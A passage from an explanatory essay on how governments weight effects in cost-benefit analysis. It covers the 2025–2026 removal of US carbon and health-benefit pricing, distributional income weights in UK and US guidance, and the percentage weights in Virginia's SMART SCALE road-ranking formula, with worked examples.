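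President Trump reversed this on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, with Executive Order 14154, "Unleashing American Energy". The order disbanded the interagency group that had produced the government's common estimates and withdrew its work. Nine days later the Department of Transportation barred its staff from using the social cost of carbon, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*. On 5 May OMB issued memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, by Jeffrey Clark (2025), the acting head of its regulatory office. The memorandum told agencies they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gases in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a statute requires them to consider emissions, it told them to do the minimum and normally count only effects inside the United States.

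USDOT rewrote its grant guidance the same month. It dropped its carbon price and returned to a 7% discount rate for all benefits and costs, under a 1992 circular, according to *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, its training slides with the rail crossing example.

The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) has since also stopped considering the social cost of carbon when it rates applications for its main programme of construction grants for public transport. It has returned to a method that judges environmental benefits using EPA's classification of local air quality.

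States can still set their own price for emissions. Caltrans's tool uses an older federal value of $48 per short ton, or about $53 per metric tonne, which is less than a quarter of the 2024 federal figure. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Standard Value Tables* (2025) also include a price per tonne and a spreadsheet for estimating how much projects such as cycle routes and roundabouts would reduce emissions.

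### One road, with and without a carbon price

Suppose a state can afford one of two projects, each costing $100 million in 2023 and lasting 20 years. The first widens a motorway, which brings $14 million a year in benefits, counting everything except carbon, and attracts 20 million extra vehicle-miles a year. The second rebuilds a set of junctions, which brings $12 million a year in benefits and leaves emissions unchanged. Both projects are invented, but the carbon values come from USDOT's November 2024 guidance.

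Under that guidance, the carbon cost of an average vehicle-mile is 13.3 cents, based on a 2035 price of $288 a tonne. This implies emissions of about 0.46 kilograms a mile, so the extra traffic would emit about 9,240 tonnes a year. The annual damage would rise from $2.2 million in 2024, at $241 a tonne, to $3.0 million in 2043, at $324. Discounted at 2%, the damage over the 20 years totals $42 million, about a fifth of the widening's benefits.

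| Calculation | Widening, benefit-cost ratio | Junctions, benefit-cost ratio | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rules, with carbon priced | 1.64 | 1.77 | Junctions |
| 2024 rules, with carbon left out | 2.06 | 1.77 | Widening |
| Current 7% rate, with carbon left out | 1.48 | 1.27 | Widening |

The carbon price changes which project wins, and it could also change the widening's rating. In the INFRA grant program, the U.S. Department of Transportation now rates a project "High" if its benefit-cost ratio is at least 2.0, and "Medium-High" if its benefits exceed its costs but the ratio is below 2.0. Pricing carbon at the 2024 discount rate would therefore move the widening from "High" to "Medium-High". The project would still pass, since its benefits exceed its costs in every row.

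The last row also shows how a change in the discount rate can hide a change in a weight. With no carbon price, the widening now ranks above the junctions. Yet its ratio has fallen from 1.64 with carbon priced to 1.48 under the current rules, because the 7% rate lowers both projects' ratios. That fall makes the new rules appear less favorable to the widening.

This result depends on how close the two projects' ratios are and how much traffic the wider road attracts. The junctions rank higher if the widening adds more than about 14 million vehicle-miles a year. If it adds the full 20 million, they rank higher if the 2024 carbon price is above roughly $170 a tonne and rises as in the federal table. At California's price, the widening would still rank higher, with a ratio of 1.97. A carbon price would probably make little difference for a project like the rail crossing, where deaths dominate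 the calculation. It matters most for projects that add a lot of driving or exist mainly to reduce it.

### Pollutants that harm people nearby

USDOT kept its prices for three kinds of pollution that damage health closer to the source. The table gives them per metric tonne, converting the current values from the short tons in Caltrans's comparison:

| Pollutant | November 2024 guidance, for 2024 (2023 dollars) | Current federal value (2024 dollars) |
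|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | $998,300 | $1,070,700 |
| Sulphur oxides | $55,800 | $60,100 |
| Nitrogen oxides | $20,800 | $22,000 |
| Carbon dioxide | $241 | None |

Fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, are priced so high because they kill people. Analysts estimate how much a tonne of emissions raises the concentration in the air, how many people breathe it and how many of them die early. They then multiply the deaths by the value of a statistical life. At the 2024 prices, 13 tonnes of fine particles counted as much as one road death.

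In its own rules, EPA no longer puts a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in its analysis of new pollution limits for gas turbines (EPA, 2026), released on 12 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). EPA will keep estimating emissions but will not price their effects until it is "confident enough in the modeling".

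EPA argues that its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision. It particularly criticises using a national average benefit per ton, which ignores how the harm from a ton varies with the weather, local air chemistry and the number of people living downwind. EPA also considers the health effects less certain where the air already meets federal standards, and wants to study whether to treat those effects separately.

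The 2024 road values came from a 2018 EPA study that used this per-ton method. A town applying for a road grant can therefore still claim about $1.07 million for each tonne of fine particles its project removes, while EPA gives the same tonne no dollar value in a rule for power plants.

Agencies can deal with the problem of averages without dropping the price. California uses different values for three types of area, from $15,100 to $69,200 per short ton of nitrogen oxides. The UK's latest appraisal update, *Forthcoming change*, includes costs per person exposed to a given rise in concentration, so that analysts who have modelled local air quality can use their results directly.

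EPA's turbine rule loosens the limit on nitrogen oxides for some large, efficient turbines that run less than half the time, and tightens limits elsewhere. EPA estimated that operators would save between $34 million and $87 million overall by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. It acknowledged that the looser limit would cause harm, but described the health effects without giving them a dollar value. In May, a second EPA (2026) analysis, on vehicle pollution, included tables of the industry's savings in dollars and of the yearly increases in emissions.

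EPA has lost two court cases over fine particles this year, but both were about the air-quality standard itself. The agency had asked a federal appeals court in Washington to strike down a tighter limit set in 2024, arguing in part that its previous leaders had failed to consider the cost to businesses. A unanimous panel refused on 26 June (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). In July a district court in California gave EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that breach the limit (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*).

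Neither ruling settles whether EPA must put a price on health. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that EPA must consider both benefits and costs but that the courts have not said exactly how. His law firm, Bracewell (2026), published the remarks.

### Is leaving an effect out neutral?

Leaving an effect out of a weighted sum gives the same total as including it with a weight of zero. A federal appeals court considered this problem after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set new fuel economy standards for light trucks in 2006. The agency had compared the standards' costs and benefits in dollars, but it gave no value to lower carbon emissions because the published estimates varied so widely. Several states and environmental groups sued. According to the Ninth Circuit's first opinion in the case, *Center for Biological Diversity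 v. NHTSA* (2007), they complained that the calculation "assigns zero value" to the reduction.

The Ninth Circuit replaced that opinion in August 2008 but again ruled against the agency. In the final opinion, *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the court held that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", partly because NHTSA had failed to put a money value on carbon emissions. The judges accepted that estimates covered a wide range, but said the value was "certainly not zero". They also noted that NHTSA had priced other uncertain effects, including congestion, noise and energy security.

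The reasoning is convincing, but the ruling has limited legal reach. The court did not tell NHTSA which price to use, and its ruling binds courts only in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers. The case also concerned a regulation under an energy conservation law, which is a different kind of document from USDOT's advice to grant applicants. Clark notes in his memorandum that he knows of no Supreme Court decision that requires agencies to put a money value on emissions. If appeals courts do require it, he tells agencies to consult the Department of Justice about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow an appeals court's reading of the law in other cases.

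The government's main argument for leaving carbon out is uncertainty. Clark lists eight unknowns, including future population and economic growth, new technology, the link between warming and economic damage, and the right discount rate. He also lists whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which is not in serious scientific doubt. The other uncertainties are real, and the wide variation in official prices gives his argument some support. During Trump's first term, EPA counted only damage inside the United States and put a tonne at about $7 with a 3% discount rate and $1 with 7%. By 2023 its central figure was $190. Clark argues that presenting such numbers alongside firmer costs misleads the public and leads to worse decisions.

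Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a range rather than use zero. If the true cost could be anywhere between $50 and $350 a tonne, zero is a worse estimate than any figure in the range. The Minnesota Department of Transportation asks analysts to run each project with low, most likely and high assumptions, and USDOT has asked for similar tests with the price of a death. Several of Clark's unknowns also affect the benefits that agencies still price. A forecast of the time that a new road will save over 20 years depends on population, economic growth and technology, and the present value of that time depends on the discount rate.

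A better argument for the government is that an effect without a price can still count. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetising "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact". Grant reviewers at the U.S. Department of Transportation likewise consider benefits that applicants describe without pricing. The weight on such an effect may be above zero, but nobody outside the agency can see what it is. With a published price of $241, a critic can redo the calculation for the widening and find the point where the decision changes. If a reviewer instead forms an impression from a paragraph about emissions, the critic has nothing to recalculate, and the next reviewer may treat the same paragraph differently.

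Critics of EPA's change think that priced effects will outweigh unpriced ones. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics research institute, argues in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that leaving out health benefits, which EPA itself used to estimate as large, tilts the analysis towards weaker rules. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar point about the attention that industry's costs now receive. The critics are probably right about the direction of the effect. By EPA's own account, reductions in fine particles and ozone supplied most or all of the benefits that had a dollar value in many past air rules, so removing them leaves little to set against the costs.

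An October 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lets agencies count some benefits of repealing rules without quantifying them, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a Regulatory Review article that discusses the memorandum, former OMB regulatory analyst Stuart Shapiro concedes that presidents of both parties have ignored inconvenient analyses. He also concedes that Biden's changes to the government's guidance, including a lower discount rate, generally favoured regulation. But he thinks earlier presidents at least felt bound by the idea that benefit-cost analysis leads to better rules. A future president who wants strict rules now has little reason to ask for a detailed analysis either, and Shapiro concludes that benefit-cost analysis will survive only outside the executive branch.

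## Weights for who gains and who loses

Standard cost-benefit analysis adds up dollars regardless of who receives them. A $1 benefit to a bus passenger earning $40,000 a year counts the same as a $1 benefit to a driver earning $160,000, although an extra dollar almost certainly does more for the passenger. A distributional weight corrects for this by treating a dollar as worth more when it goes to a poorer person and less when it goes to a richer one. The British Treasury has encouraged such weights since 2003, and the White House allowed them from late 2023 until early 2025. Analysts in both countries have rarely used them.

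### From income to a weight

The derivation starts with how much wellbeing, u, a person gets from an income of y. Economists often assume this curve:

u(y) = y^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

Its slope, y^(−ε), is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. The slope falls as income rises, and ε, the elasticity of marginal utility, sets how fast. A 1% rise in income cuts the value of an extra dollar by about ε%. (When ε is exactly 1, the curve is a logarithm and its slope is 1/y.) Dividing the slope at a person's own income by the slope at a reference income, usually the national median, gives the weight:

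weight = (reference income / own income)^ε

At an elasticity of 1.4, someone on half the reference income has a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and someone on twice the reference income has a weight of 0.5^1.4, or about 0.38. A dollar for the poorer person therefore counts as much as about seven dollars for the richer one.

| Income relative to the reference | ε = 0 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.3 | ε = 1.4 | ε = 1.6 |
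|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Half | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Four times | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, call these weights "utility-weights" because they are meant to correct the bias that unequal incomes create in willingness to pay. A government could also give extra priority to the wellbeing of people who are badly off, which would raise their weights further.

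Suppose a city with a reference income of $80,000 can build either express lanes or bus lanes at the same cost. Drivers earning $160,000 would together be willing to pay $10 million a year for the express lanes, and bus passengers earning $40,000 would be willing to pay $5 million for the bus lanes. Without weights, the express lanes are worth twice as much. At an elasticity of 1.4, they are worth $3.8 million and the bus lanes $13.2 million. Any elasticity above 0.5 puts the bus lanes first, so the city doesn't need to settle on an exact value. But if the drivers earned $100,000 and the passengers $70,000, the bus lanes would come first only at an elasticity above 1.9.

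The weights also apply to costs. If the passengers had to pay for the bus lanes through higher fares, every dollar of fares would count 2.6 times. A project that costs poor people more than it gives them therefore looks worse with weights than without them.

### Choosing the elasticity

Economists estimate the elasticity from how people choose between having more money when it is plentiful and having more when it is scarce. Insurance buyers give up money in good years to have more in bad ones, and savers move money from their working lives to retirement. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, puts the range in recent research at 1.2 to 2.0.

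These choices show how the value of a dollar changes for one person. The weights compare different people, which is harder. W. Kip Viscusi, the Vanderbilt economist whose wage studies underlie much of the federal price of a death, raised this problem as a government peer reviewer and published his comments as Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*. Suppose someone's wellbeing is really b × u(y), where b measures how strongly that person feels every gain and loss. Doubling b doubles the payoff from every option, so the person makes the same choices as before and no data on insurance or savings can reveal b. But b does matter when an analyst compares two people. The full weight would be:

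weight = (own b / reference b) × (reference income / own income)^ε

The usual formula assumes that b is the same for everyone. James Hammitt, a Harvard economist, argues that every method of estimating the weights needs strong assumptions of this kind, and concludes that governments must choose the weights by judgement (Hammitt 2026). Treating everyone as equally able to benefit from money is a reasonable judgement. Evidence can still rule out some numbers, such as an elasticity of zero, which cannot explain why people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

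### British weights, seldom used

In the UK the weights come from the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies and projects. Its 2003 edition encouraged analysts to use distributional weights and required a justification for leaving them out, according to *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026). The 2022 edition recommended an elasticity of 1.3, slightly below the American figure.

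The Treasury also uses this elasticity, but with a different value, in its discount rate, where it is the η that reduces the value of money to people in a richer future. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0, though it lists published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. If the elasticity measured only how fast money loses value as people get richer, the Treasury would have to use the same value for both purposes.

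Cecot and colleagues examined 907 cost-benefit analyses of proposed policies in the US, the UK and the European Union from 2016 to 2020. Only five used distributional weights. All five were among the 489 British analyses, and most concerned policies that move income between rich and poor. The sample generally leaves out public spending programmes, where the Treasury has more control, so weights may be more common there. Among regulations, a requirement to justify omitting weights has had almost no effect.

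In February 2026, HM Treasury published a much shorter edition of its Green Book and withdrew the earlier ones. *The Green Book* (2026) counts distributional effects as part of a proposal's social value. Corry (2026), in *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, welcomes the update but argues that bringing more productive investment to all parts of the country depends mainly on political will.

Transport officials are working out how to use distributional weights. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study by the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies, reviews the department's method and covers benefits that pass from one market to another. If landlords rather than poor tenants end up with the gain from a faster bus, that gain should get a lower weight.

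### The American weights of 2023

Federal agencies analyse their regulations under Circular A-4, a guide from the White House budget office, OMB. In the 2003 version, OMB asked agencies to describe who gains and who loses but did not mention weights. In April 2023 it published a draft that included the formula, with the median American income as the reference and an elasticity of 1.4. The weights were optional, but an agency that used them could present the weighted total as its main result.

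The draft drew 4,492 public comments, according to *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025). A similar draft for federal spending, Circular A-94, drew 50. Robinson suggests that regulations attract more attention because they impose direct costs on industries, which often fight them.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research and grantmaking organisation, was among the supporters. In its comment letter, Equitable Growth (2023) also objected to how agencies treat transfers, which are payments from one group to another. In 2019 the Trump administration proposed tighter rules for food aid, and the analysis counted billions of dollars in cuts only as a transfer from recipients to the government. In a standard calculation, a dollar lost and a dollar gained cancel out. With income weights based on an elasticity of 1.4, taking a dollar from a household on half the median income and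 giving it to one on the median counts as a net loss of $1.64.

OMB also sought reviews from nine experts. One of them, Glenn Blomquist, later compared their advice in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). He reports that all but one wanted the standard calculation to remain the main one. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale strongly supported allowing weights, but only alongside a standard analysis, because researchers had little experience applying them. Joseph Cordes of George Washington University thought the weighting was "best left to decision-makers and the political process". The exception was Christina Romer of Berkeley, who did not say which total should come first. She asked agencies to publish costs and benefits for each income group before applying any weights.

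OMB issued the final text on 9 November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) found that the final version kept the formula and the elasticity of 1.4. Agencies still had to publish the standard total whether or not they used weights. OMB added that they should not make the weighted total their main result if it was less informative about people's welfare, and let them choose another elasticity where it suited a particular rule. These changes only partly addressed the reviewers' concerns, since agencies could still make a weighted total their main result.

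The circular applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. At the end of that month, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it. OMB did so in February and brought back the 2003 version. Robinson noted in May 2025 that OMB had not yet withdrawn the revised Circular A-94, which contained the same weights for federal spending.

### What happened when analysts applied them

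Acland spent 2024 at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The analysis accompanied a proposal of 27 December 2024 to make cosmetics companies test talc-containing products for asbestos. OMB rescinded the circular less than two months later.

Acland calculates a single average weight for each group that a rule affects. In the talc case, the average weight was 1.40 for consumers' benefits and 1.96 for their costs. The same population of shoppers gained safety and paid higher prices, but the households with the largest costs were poorer than those with the largest benefits. In Acland's example of a close decision, a rule that gave consumers $10 million in benefits and $9 million in costs would pass the standard test. With the weights, its benefits would be worth $14.0 million and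 its costs $17.6 million.

The cost to the companies had an average weight of 1.03, although people who own shares directly are mostly well off and had a weight of only 0.45. The average is higher because Acland attributes almost 40% of US shares to nonprofit organisations and assumes that their work benefits the whole population equally. A dollar spread evenly over the population has an average weight of about 2, because the very high weights for the poorest people outweigh the low ones for the richest. The assumption of equal benefit is questionable for university endowments, which are among the largest nonprofit investors and may do more for better-off families. Without it, the weight on company costs would be much lower.

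A second case shows that weights can also make little difference. The federal workplace safety agency estimated that a proposed rule to protect workers from heat would bring $9.2 billion in benefits at a cost of $7.8 billion, a ratio of 1.18. The weights raised that ratio only to 1.29, though Acland had expected a considerable increase. Workers who face extreme heat did not live mainly in very poor households, and their average weight was 1.02.

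Critics of the circular doubted that agencies could do such work at all. In an August 2023 letter to OMB, former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and editors of its journal wrote that most agencies "do not have the experience or tools". Acland's answer is to build a stand-in for the affected population from existing surveys. For the heat rule, this meant finding people in census data whose job, industry and state would expose them to heat. That shows the work is feasible, but the analyst has to make many choices along the way:

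- Incomes before tax exaggerate the gap between rich and poor, so weights based on them favour the poor too much.
- An income of $60,000 supports a single person better than a family of five.
- Using the middle of an income band understates the weight. With a reference income of $80,000, the average weight for incomes running evenly from $20,000 to $60,000 is 3.1, but the weight at $40,000 is 2.6.
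- The formula gives enormous weights to the very poor, so Acland and Greenberg cap them at 5 and set a floor of 0.2 for the rich. At an elasticity of 1.4, these limits take effect below about a third of the reference income and above about three times it.

Acland calls the two limits "an arbitrary choice" and thinks it matters more that analysts agree on them. He has found that the limits sometimes noticeably change the result.

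### Whose values are in the formula?

Viscusi objects that the weights reflected the Biden administration's view of social welfare rather than society's. In 2023 he predicted that no Republican or centrist Democratic administration would keep them, and the Republican administration that followed did not. He also complains that the circular gave readers an opaque formula instead of the weights, so few people would notice how much less it counted effects on richer households.

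The standard method also uses weights, because adding up dollars gives everyone a weight of one, which is the same formula with an elasticity of zero. Two of the peer reviewers acknowledged this, according to Blomquist. Romer noted that "conventionally weighted" was a better term than "unweighted". Scott Farrow of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, advised OMB to keep zero as the main assumption, partly for continuity, and pointed out that transfers cancel out only at that value.

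The standard method counts every dollar equally, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of richer people. If the true elasticity is 1.4, the wellbeing of someone on twice the median income gets 2.6 times as much weight as that of someone on the median, and the wellbeing of someone on half the median gets 0.38 times as much. No law requires these weights either, but they have a longer record, since administrations of both parties worked with the 2003 circular for two decades. That record is a good reason to keep publishing the standard total, but it doesn't justify calling the total neutral.

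Viscusi also argues that economists should measure efficiency and leave redistribution to policies designed for it. Suppose a rule costs households on the median income $2 million and brings $1 million in benefits to households on half the median. If the poorer households' benefits are given a weight of 2.6, they count as $2.6 million and the rule passes. But if the median-income households instead paid the poorer households $1.5 million in cash through a tax, both groups would be $500,000 better off than under the rule, before counting the cost of raising the tax.

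This argument is strong when the cash payment is a real alternative. A transport or safety agency usually has no power to make one, and legislatures rarely compensate the people who lose from a particular rule. The agency then has to choose between adopting the rule and doing nothing, with no payment in either case.

Both sides agree that agencies should publish results by income group, which would let readers apply any elasticity they liked, including zero. Viscusi wants OMB to set standard groups so that agencies cannot pick the most flattering ones. Agencies rarely provide results by group. Only three of the 907 analyses that Cecot and colleagues studied calculated the net benefit for any population group, so the critics' preferred alternative was even rarer than the weights.

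### The weights and the price of a death

In its final circular, OMB told agencies not to apply income weights to the value of preventing a death, because using the same value for everyone already favours the poor. At an elasticity of 1.4, weighting the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million would value preventing a death at $37 million for someone on half the median income and $5.4 million for someone on twice the median.

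The reasoning is partly sound, because poorer people would pay less for safety, so valuing everyone's safety at the average price gives them a hidden extra weight. Viscusi puts this weight at 1.9 for workers at the 10th percentile of income, 1.4 at the 25th percentile, 1.3 for the median Hispanic worker and 1.2 for the median Black worker. But OMB assumed that the hidden weight exactly equals the explicit one, which is true only if willingness to pay for safety also rises with income at an elasticity of 1.4. Viscusi found no evidence for this in OMB's documents, and the Department of Transportation uses an elasticity of 1.0.

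At an income elasticity of 1.0, the weights would raise the value of saving the life of someone on half the median income from $7.1 million to $18.7 million, and lower the value for someone on twice the median from $28.4 million to $10.8 million. Applied consistently, the weights would value saving the poorer person about 1.7 times as highly. OMB could have defended the exception more simply by saying that a public agency should value everyone's life equally, but it would then have had to admit that the formula does not capture everything people believe about fairness.

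Uniform values of travel time raise the same problem. An agency that values every traveller's hour at $21.80 has already removed at least part of the effect of income, so adding the full weight would correct for that part twice.

### Equity without income weights

Many agencies consider equity without using an income-based formula. They can score it separately, as Virginia does with a small share of points for disadvantaged people's access to jobs. They can also reserve a share of the benefits or guarantee a minimum level of service.

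The Biden administration's Justice40 initiative set a goal that disadvantaged groups should receive 40% of the benefits of the programmes it covered. A goal like this implicitly gives extra weight to benefits for those groups, without anyone having to state the weight. Suppose a programme brings $100 million in benefits, of which $34 million goes to disadvantaged areas. To reach 40%, the agency replaces a project worth $10 million to other areas with one worth $6 million to a disadvantaged area. It has then treated each dollar of benefit to the disadvantaged area as worth at least $1.67 of benefit to other areas. The extra weight disappears once the programme passes 40%.

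A set-aside also depends on who qualifies. Viscusi reports that agencies defined disadvantage very differently under Justice40, using criteria that included living in a rural area, being over 65, living near a highway, and being Black or Hispanic. OMB never explained how the initiative should fit with its income weights, which used none of these characteristics.

A minimum level of service protects the worst off directly. A city might promise every district an hourly evening bus, even where the route costs $25 per trip and the same money would pay for five trips elsewhere. Up to the minimum, one trip in that district counts for at least five elsewhere. Above it, the district gets no special treatment. Guaranteeing a minimum resembles using a very high elasticity, at which only the poorest people's gains would matter. It also resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities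 should benefit the least advantaged.

The Trump administration ended the preferences in Justice40, but the Department of Transportation continued to favour some places over others. On 29 January 2025, the day the department barred its staff from using the social cost of carbon, Secretary Sean Duffy ordered its programmes to give preference, where practicable and lawful, to communities with marriage and birth rates above the national average. The order linked this preference to the difficulties families with young children face when travelling.

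Those difficulties are real, but a community's birth rate is a crude measure of them. The preference benefits a childless couple in a town with many births but not a large family in a town with few. The order also set no weight for the preference, so applicants cannot work out how much a higher birth rate counts compared with benefits to travellers. A district beside a highway, where many residents are over 65, could have qualified as disadvantaged under some agencies' Justice40 rules. It would probably lose out under the 2025 order, because places with many older residents tend to have fewer births.

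## Percentage weights in formulas that rank road projects

Nearly every factor in Virginia's SMART SCALE formula has a published percentage weight, unlike the preference in Secretary Duffy's order. These percentages are harder to interpret than prices in dollars, although they look simpler.

### How Virginia got its weights

Virginia's legislature created the process in 2014. According to *SMART SCALE* (Schewel 2026), a presentation by the state's deputy secretary of transportation, the old way of choosing projects was opaque and seemed political, and the state wasted money on parts of projects that nobody finished. A Democratic governor and a Republican speaker of the House backed the bill, and both chambers passed it unanimously.

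The law lists congestion, economic development, accessibility, safety and environmental quality as factors, and adds land use in metropolitan areas with more than 200,000 people. Apart from requiring congestion to rank highest in Northern Virginia and Hampton Roads, it leaves the weights to the Commonwealth Transportation Board. The current ones appear in the Commonwealth Transportation Board's *Adoption of the Transportation Efficient Land Use Factor* (2024):

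| Area type | Safety | Congestion | Accessibility | Economic development | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: major urban regions | 15% | 45% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| B: other large urban areas | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| C: medium and small urban areas | 30% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| D: rural areas | 40% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

Land use has no percentage of its own. It multiplies the sum of the other five factors by up to two.

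*SMART SCALE Typology Change Request* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the board considered 9, 18 and 35 area types before settling on four, each with its own weights. Regional planning bodies then helped choose which of the four would apply to them, and they can still ask the board for a change. The rural counties around Charlottesville moved from type C to type D in December 2025, according to their planning commission's announcement, *SMART SCALE Area Type Change Approved* (TJPDC). The move raised their safety weight from 30% to 40% and halved their congestion weight. The counties had a fair argument, since every other rural planning district was already type D, but the bodies that apply for the money still have a say in the weights that determine their scores.

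### One project, step by step

The Commonwealth Transportation Board's *SMART SCALE Technical Guide* (2025) uses the type A weights to calculate the score of an example, Project 2, which competes with three other projects.

1. Analysts compare each of the project's effects with the best in the pool. Project 2 would save 166 person-hours of delay and the best project 21,132, so Project 2 gets 0.8 out of 100. It would let the road carry 747 more people at peak times, against 53,200 for the best project, which gives it 1.4.
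2. They combine the measures within each factor. These two measures each make up half of the congestion factor, so Project 2's congestion value is 1.1.
3. They multiply each factor's value by its weight and add up the results, which gives 1.33.
4. They turn the land use value, 73.2, into a multiplier of 1.73. This raises the total to 2.30.
5. They divide by the money requested, in tens of millions of dollars. Project 2 asks for $12.4 million, so its final score is 2.30/1.24, or 1.85.

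Repeating the calculation with the rural weights shows how much the area type alone can matter:

| | Project 2's value | Points with type A weights | Points with type D weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.1 | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| Congestion | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Accessibility | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Economic development | 2.6 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Environment | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 1.33 | 2.58 |
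| After the land use multiplier | | 2.30 | 4.46 |
| Final score | | 1.85 | 3.60 |

The rural weights nearly double the project's score, although its effects and cost are the same. A real rural project would also have different traffic and land use, so this doesn't predict how the project would score if it were moved.

The difference matters because projects from different area types compete for the same money. In one of SMART SCALE's two funding programmes, projects compete within a highway district, which can contain several area types. In the other, they compete statewide. Preventing the same crashes earns 2.7 times as many points in a rural area as in Northern Virginia, before the land use multiplier. The US Department of Transportation, by contrast, uses one national value for preventing a death.

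Virginia varies the weights because regions have different needs. A project on a rural road with little traffic can earn almost no points for congestion, so under the urban weights it would compete for barely half of the points. That is a reasonable argument about sharing money between regions, but it doesn't show that a crash in the country is worse than one in a city, as the statewide ranking assumes.

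### Dividing by the request

The law requires the Commonwealth Transportation Board to consider benefits relative to a project's cost, but the board chose to divide benefits by the money requested from the state programme. Project 2 would cost $20 million in total, including $7.6 million from other sources. Dividing by the total cost would give a score of 1.15, and leaving out the $7.6 million raises that score by 61%. The board defends this method as a way to stretch limited state and federal funds. But it favours places that can raise their own money, a concern that Schewel acknowledges.

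Dividing a project's benefit by the funding requested can affect its rank far more than the weights do. Schewel gives the example of John Marshall Highway, where the applicant first asked for $25 million to rebuild and widen 1.8 miles of road. That project had a benefit of 0.8 and ranked 369th of 404. The applicant then worked with the state to study cheaper safety measures and applied again in 2019 with a $1.6 million plan for rumble strips, reflectors, signs and lighting. The benefit rose about fivefold, to 4.1, while the cost fell by a factor of nearly 16, and the new plan ranked 13th of 433. This is a good result for the state's budget, but the same rule makes it hard for large projects to rank well. In Round 6, the latest completed round, staff recommended none of the 18 projects that asked for $75 million or more.

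### A percentage of what?

A 45% weight on congestion applies to a project's share of the best result in the pool, so the time a project must save to earn one point depends on that result. In Project 2's pool, the best project earns 22.5 points (half of 45) for saving 21,132 person-hours, or one point for about every 939 hours. If that project withdrew, the next best would earn the same 22.5 points for saving only 1,333 hours, or one point for about every 59 hours, although the published weight would still be 45%.

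The score of the I-64 High Rise Bridge in Hampton Roads also depended on which projects it competed against. In the first round its congestion value was 24.3, because a much larger project on Interstate 66 in Northern Virginia set the top of the scale. By the second round that project had left the pool, and the bridge's value rose to 100. Congestion had a weight of 45%, so the bridge's points for it rose from 10.9 to 45. The Commonwealth Transportation Board acknowledges that the bridge's benefits did not quadruple, but defends a relative scale as better than an arbitrary definition of a good project.

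If the effect were only to raise every score by the same proportion, it would do no harm. But it changes the value of congestion relative to the other factors, which can reverse the order of two projects. Suppose two projects in a type A area request the same amount, and only their congestion and safety values differ:

| | Congestion value | Safety value | Points with the large project in the pool | Points after it leaves |
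|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 21.5 |
| Project Y | 4 | 45 | 8.6 | 14.2 |

Project Y ranks higher at first. When an applicant in another part of the state withdraws the large project, all the congestion values rise by a factor of 4.1, as the bridge's did, and Project X moves ahead. The withdrawal changes how many hours of delay count as much as one crash in the formula.

### Asking about the swing

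Decision analysts use a method called swing weighting to tie each weight to a range of outcomes. They ask people to imagine a project that performs as badly as possible on every measure, then choose the measure they would most like to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points. People rate the other swings against it, and the analyst scales the points into weights that add up to 100%.

In Virginia, board members using this method would compare saving 21,132 person-hours with preventing a stated number of crashes. Weights of 45% for congestion and 15% for safety would be right only if the members thought that saving those hours was worth three times as much as preventing those crashes. They might well think so, but asking them how important congestion is in general would not establish it.

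If the range shrinks, the weight has to shrink too to keep the exchange rates between factors constant. When the I-66 project left, the best available improvement in congestion fell to 24.3% of its earlier size. If the board had been using today's type A weights, and the best results on the other factors had stayed the same, it would have had to cut the congestion weight from 45% to about 17%. The safety weight would have risen to 23% and accessibility to 38%. State law would have forbidden this in Hampton Roads, where congestion must have the highest percentage, even though that requirement doesn't determine how much an hour of delay counts.

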